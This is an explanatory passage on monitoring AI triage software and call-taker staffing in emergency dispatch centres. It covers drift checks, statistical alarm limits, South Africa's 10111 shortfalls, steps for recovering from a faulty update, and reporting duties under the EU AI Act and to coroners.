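A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it, for example if a new illness spreads or call-takers start writing shorter notes. Spangler and colleagues checked for this by comparing risk scores with patients' later vital signs, and retrained their model when the two seemed to match less closely.

Outcome records can take months to arrive, so the centre also needs a faster warning. The simplest is to track the share of calls that the software marks for diversion each day. If that share jumps from 6% to 9% in a week, either the callers or the software has changed. The centre can find out which by running the same few hundred old calls through the software again and checking for different scores, which would mean the software has changed.

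A centre also needs separate results for each language. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre that serves a city of 900,000 and uses machine translation for callers who speak little English. The software company had given staff no evaluation data or quality checks, and no human translator checked the output during or after calls, so the centre couldn't know whether the tool worked equally well in each language. To find out, it could have bilingual staff review a random sample of calls in each language.

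Each group of callers needs its own sample. If 10% of diverted callers speak Spanish, a general sample of 149 contains about 15 of them. If 2% of Spanish speakers' diversions were wrong, those 15 reviews would have only a 26% chance of including a wrong one. Reviewers can test a model for some kinds of bias before they have enough real calls by using paired transcripts, as Guey and colleagues did.

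In the English study of linked calls, children under five made up 36.5% of the patients whom clinicians had rated as low urgency but who needed very urgent care on arrival at hospital. After the researchers adjusted for symptoms, service and other factors, neither age nor sex was clearly associated with this kind of underestimate. The raw count still suggests that the harm might be concentrated among young children, even if clinicians assessed them as accurately as similar adults.

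*The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in 2023, 29.7% of severely injured women were not met by a trauma team when they reached hospital, compared with 21.7% of men. These figures include only hospitals that systematically searched for under-triaged patients. A hospital or dispatch centre that doesn't search for such patients may appear to have none.

### Watching a shift as it happens

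The duty manager should be able to see the forecast next to the actual number of calls, the number of call-takers present, the average handling time and the share of calls answered within 15 seconds. If that share drops, the manager can use the other figures to help find out why. For example, if two call-takers are missing, they need to be replaced, but if calls are taking longer than planned, slow software may be the cause.

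A control limit marks how far a figure can fall before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the staffing example, ten call-takers answer 93% of 120 calls an hour within 15 seconds. If each call had an independent 93% chance, the standard deviation of the hourly share would be about 2.3 percentage points. A common rule puts the limit three standard deviations below the normal level:

$$0.93 - 3\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{120}} \approx 0.86$$

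When calls run 20% above forecast, the expected share is 80%, well below the 86% limit, so an alarm should sound.

However, calls in a queue aren't independent. When all ten call-takers are busy, everyone who rings during the next minute may have to wait, so late answers come in clusters. Under Erlang C's assumptions, the hourly share has a standard deviation of roughly 8 points, which would put a limit of three standard deviations at about 70%. The 86% limit is much too tight and would cause many false alarms on correctly staffed evenings. Staff would learn to ignore the alarms, or somebody would rank them as unimportant, as happened with Intrado's alarms in 2014.

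The duty manager should still check the other figures after an hour at 80%, but that hour alone isn't good evidence that the roster is wrong. Averaging over four hours cuts the standard deviation to about 4 points and puts the limit at 81%, so a sustained 80% would trigger the alarm, but only after most of the evening had passed.

Counting calls gives an earlier warning, and two unstaffed positions are obvious as soon as the shift starts. If the forecast is 240 calls over two hours and calls arrive at random around it, the standard deviation is about 15 calls. A 20% excess, or 288 calls, is then just over three standard deviations above the forecast. Call volumes in Quebec varied much more than this calculation assumes, so a centre should set its limits from its own past shifts, for instance at the level that only one properly staffed hour in 100 fell below.

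### South Africa's missing ratio

South Africa's police emergency number, 10111, shows what happens when a service can't easily compare staffing with call volume, although the problem there involved ordinary phone systems and rosters, not AI. The service recorded 1,790,428 abandoned calls in the 2025–26 financial year, about 20% of the total, according to The Citizen's *10111*. That figure counts calls, not people, and includes some that the system disconnected.

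The police ministry described the ratio of call-takers to calls as "severely inadequate". Ian Cameron, who chairs parliament's police committee, said the police couldn't give an accurate ratio without extracting staffing records by hand, shift by shift. The ministry was probably right about the shortage, but without those records nobody could readily tell which hours were worst or how many more call-takers each centre needed.

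The Citizen's *Here is the alarming number of 10111 calls dropped or unanswered* reports an average wait of only 13 seconds at the Midrand centre, although 14% of its 4.4 million calls were dropped or unanswered. Cape Town's average was 26 seconds, with 29% dropped or unanswered. These averages cover only answered calls, so a caller who gave up after three minutes doesn't affect them. A centre should also record how long people waited before they hung up.

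The records already had gaps. In *Police admit to millions of dropped 10111 calls, service centres severely understaffed*, Ontong (2023) reported that only 1,315 of 3,344 required staff were in place in April 2022, and that three provinces had no data on dropped calls. According to The Citizen's *Here's how much it costs to operate the 10111 hotline*, the police didn't upgrade the phone system in the five years to 2026, and a tender for new dispatch software collapsed that April. Head Topics, a news aggregator, adds in *South Africa 10111 Police System Lacks Security Patches and Modern Support* that a system error had made three earlier years of Cape Town's data inaccessible, and a centre can't calculate what a normal hour looks like without its past data.

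The ministry also said its systems limited its ability to track who was accountable for mishandled calls. After one 10111 incident, Cameron said in a statement from the Parliament of South Africa that "accountability cannot stop with the operator" who took the call.

### What to do after finding an error

Suppose a software update on Monday makes a triage tool suggest diversion too readily. Diversions rise from 60 to 90 a day, and a reviewer finds the cause on Thursday afternoon. The centre should prioritise the callers at immediate risk.

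1. Protect the people who are waiting now. A clinician calls back diverted patients who haven't yet received care, starting with symptoms such as chest pain, and sends ambulances where needed. In a capacity failure, this step means passing calls to a neighbouring centre and moving trained supervisors onto the phones.
2. Switch to the fallback. The duty manager, who needs the authority to do this at any hour, turns the prompts off, and call-takers use the question protocol alone.
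3. Restore a safe setting. The centre saves a copy of the faulty version and goes back to the last one that worked. Thursday afternoon is a bad time to invent a new threshold. If the error was in a roster, a safe setting may mean the fixed staffing minimum until somebody has checked the forecast.
4. Find and contact everyone else affected. Running the week's calls through the old version shows which results change, which here should be about 100 callers. The centre should contact the most recent first, since most deaths and repeat contacts are likely to come within three days. After a capacity failure, it calls back people who hung up.
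5. Preserve the evidence. This includes recordings, transcripts, software versions, settings, rosters and the record of who changed what. Someone should stop automatic deletion as soon as the callers are safe. The AI Act's minimum of six months for logs is far too short for an inquest, and the findings on Nick Panagiotopoulos's death in 2021 came out in 2026.
6. Report the error to the provider and to any authority that has to know.
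7. Test before restarting. The corrected software should handle the affected calls properly, then run silently on new ones. If 598 random diversions contain no mistakes, the centre can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. It can then restart on a single shift.

Calling back 100 people would take more than eight hours if each call lasted five minutes. Call-takers also need that time for new emergencies, so off-duty staff or nurses should make the calls where possible.

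### Reporting to regulators and coroners

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health that the system caused "directly or indirectly". If a patient dies because a call-taker accepted the system's wrong low priority, the provider could therefore have to report the death, even though a human made the final decision.

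The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. For a death, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The first report can be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, but the centre can still turn the tool off. Under Article 26, a centre that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority.

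These duties should take practical effect for dispatch tools in December 2027. The time limits start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. A centre that never learns what happened to diverted callers will have few incidents to report, so the duty works best for centres that already check outcomes. The duty probably won't cover a staffing forecast.

In England and Wales, a coroner can examine both kinds of error, whether or not AI was involved. If an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation with the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to say what action it will take or explain why it will take none. The reports and replies are normally published, so other centres can learn from them. The coroner can't order a particular change, and an inquest can't decide civil liability or name anyone as criminally liable.

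Coroners don't investigate every death. A heart attack is a natural cause, so a doctor may certify the death without knowing that the ambulance took 70 minutes to arrive. The ambulance service should tell the coroner when a delay may have contributed to a death, but it can do that only if it has linked the death to the call.

### What families are told

Health providers in England, including ambulance services, have a legal duty of candour. When a patient dies or suffers significant harm in a safety incident, the provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a truthful account of what it knows, apologise, explain what it will investigate and follow up in writing. An apology isn't in itself an admission of liability. Wales has a similar duty.

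The duty doesn't mention software, but an account that left out a wrong recommendation would hardly be complete. In the invented heart attack case, though, the service shouldn't tell the widow that her husband would have lived with a faster response, because at that stage nobody knows.

The AI Act will also let people ask a deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. The Act gives this right to the affected person, so it is unclear whether a bereaved family could use it.

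Families affected by a capacity failure may learn much less. If a man dies while his daughter is waiting for her emergency call to be answered, the ambulance service may have no patient record for him, and it could argue that he wasn't yet its patient. Nobody is then clearly obliged to tell her that the shift was two call-takers short. The centre can still trace her number from the abandoned call, contact her, and give her the staffing levels and waiting times for that hour.
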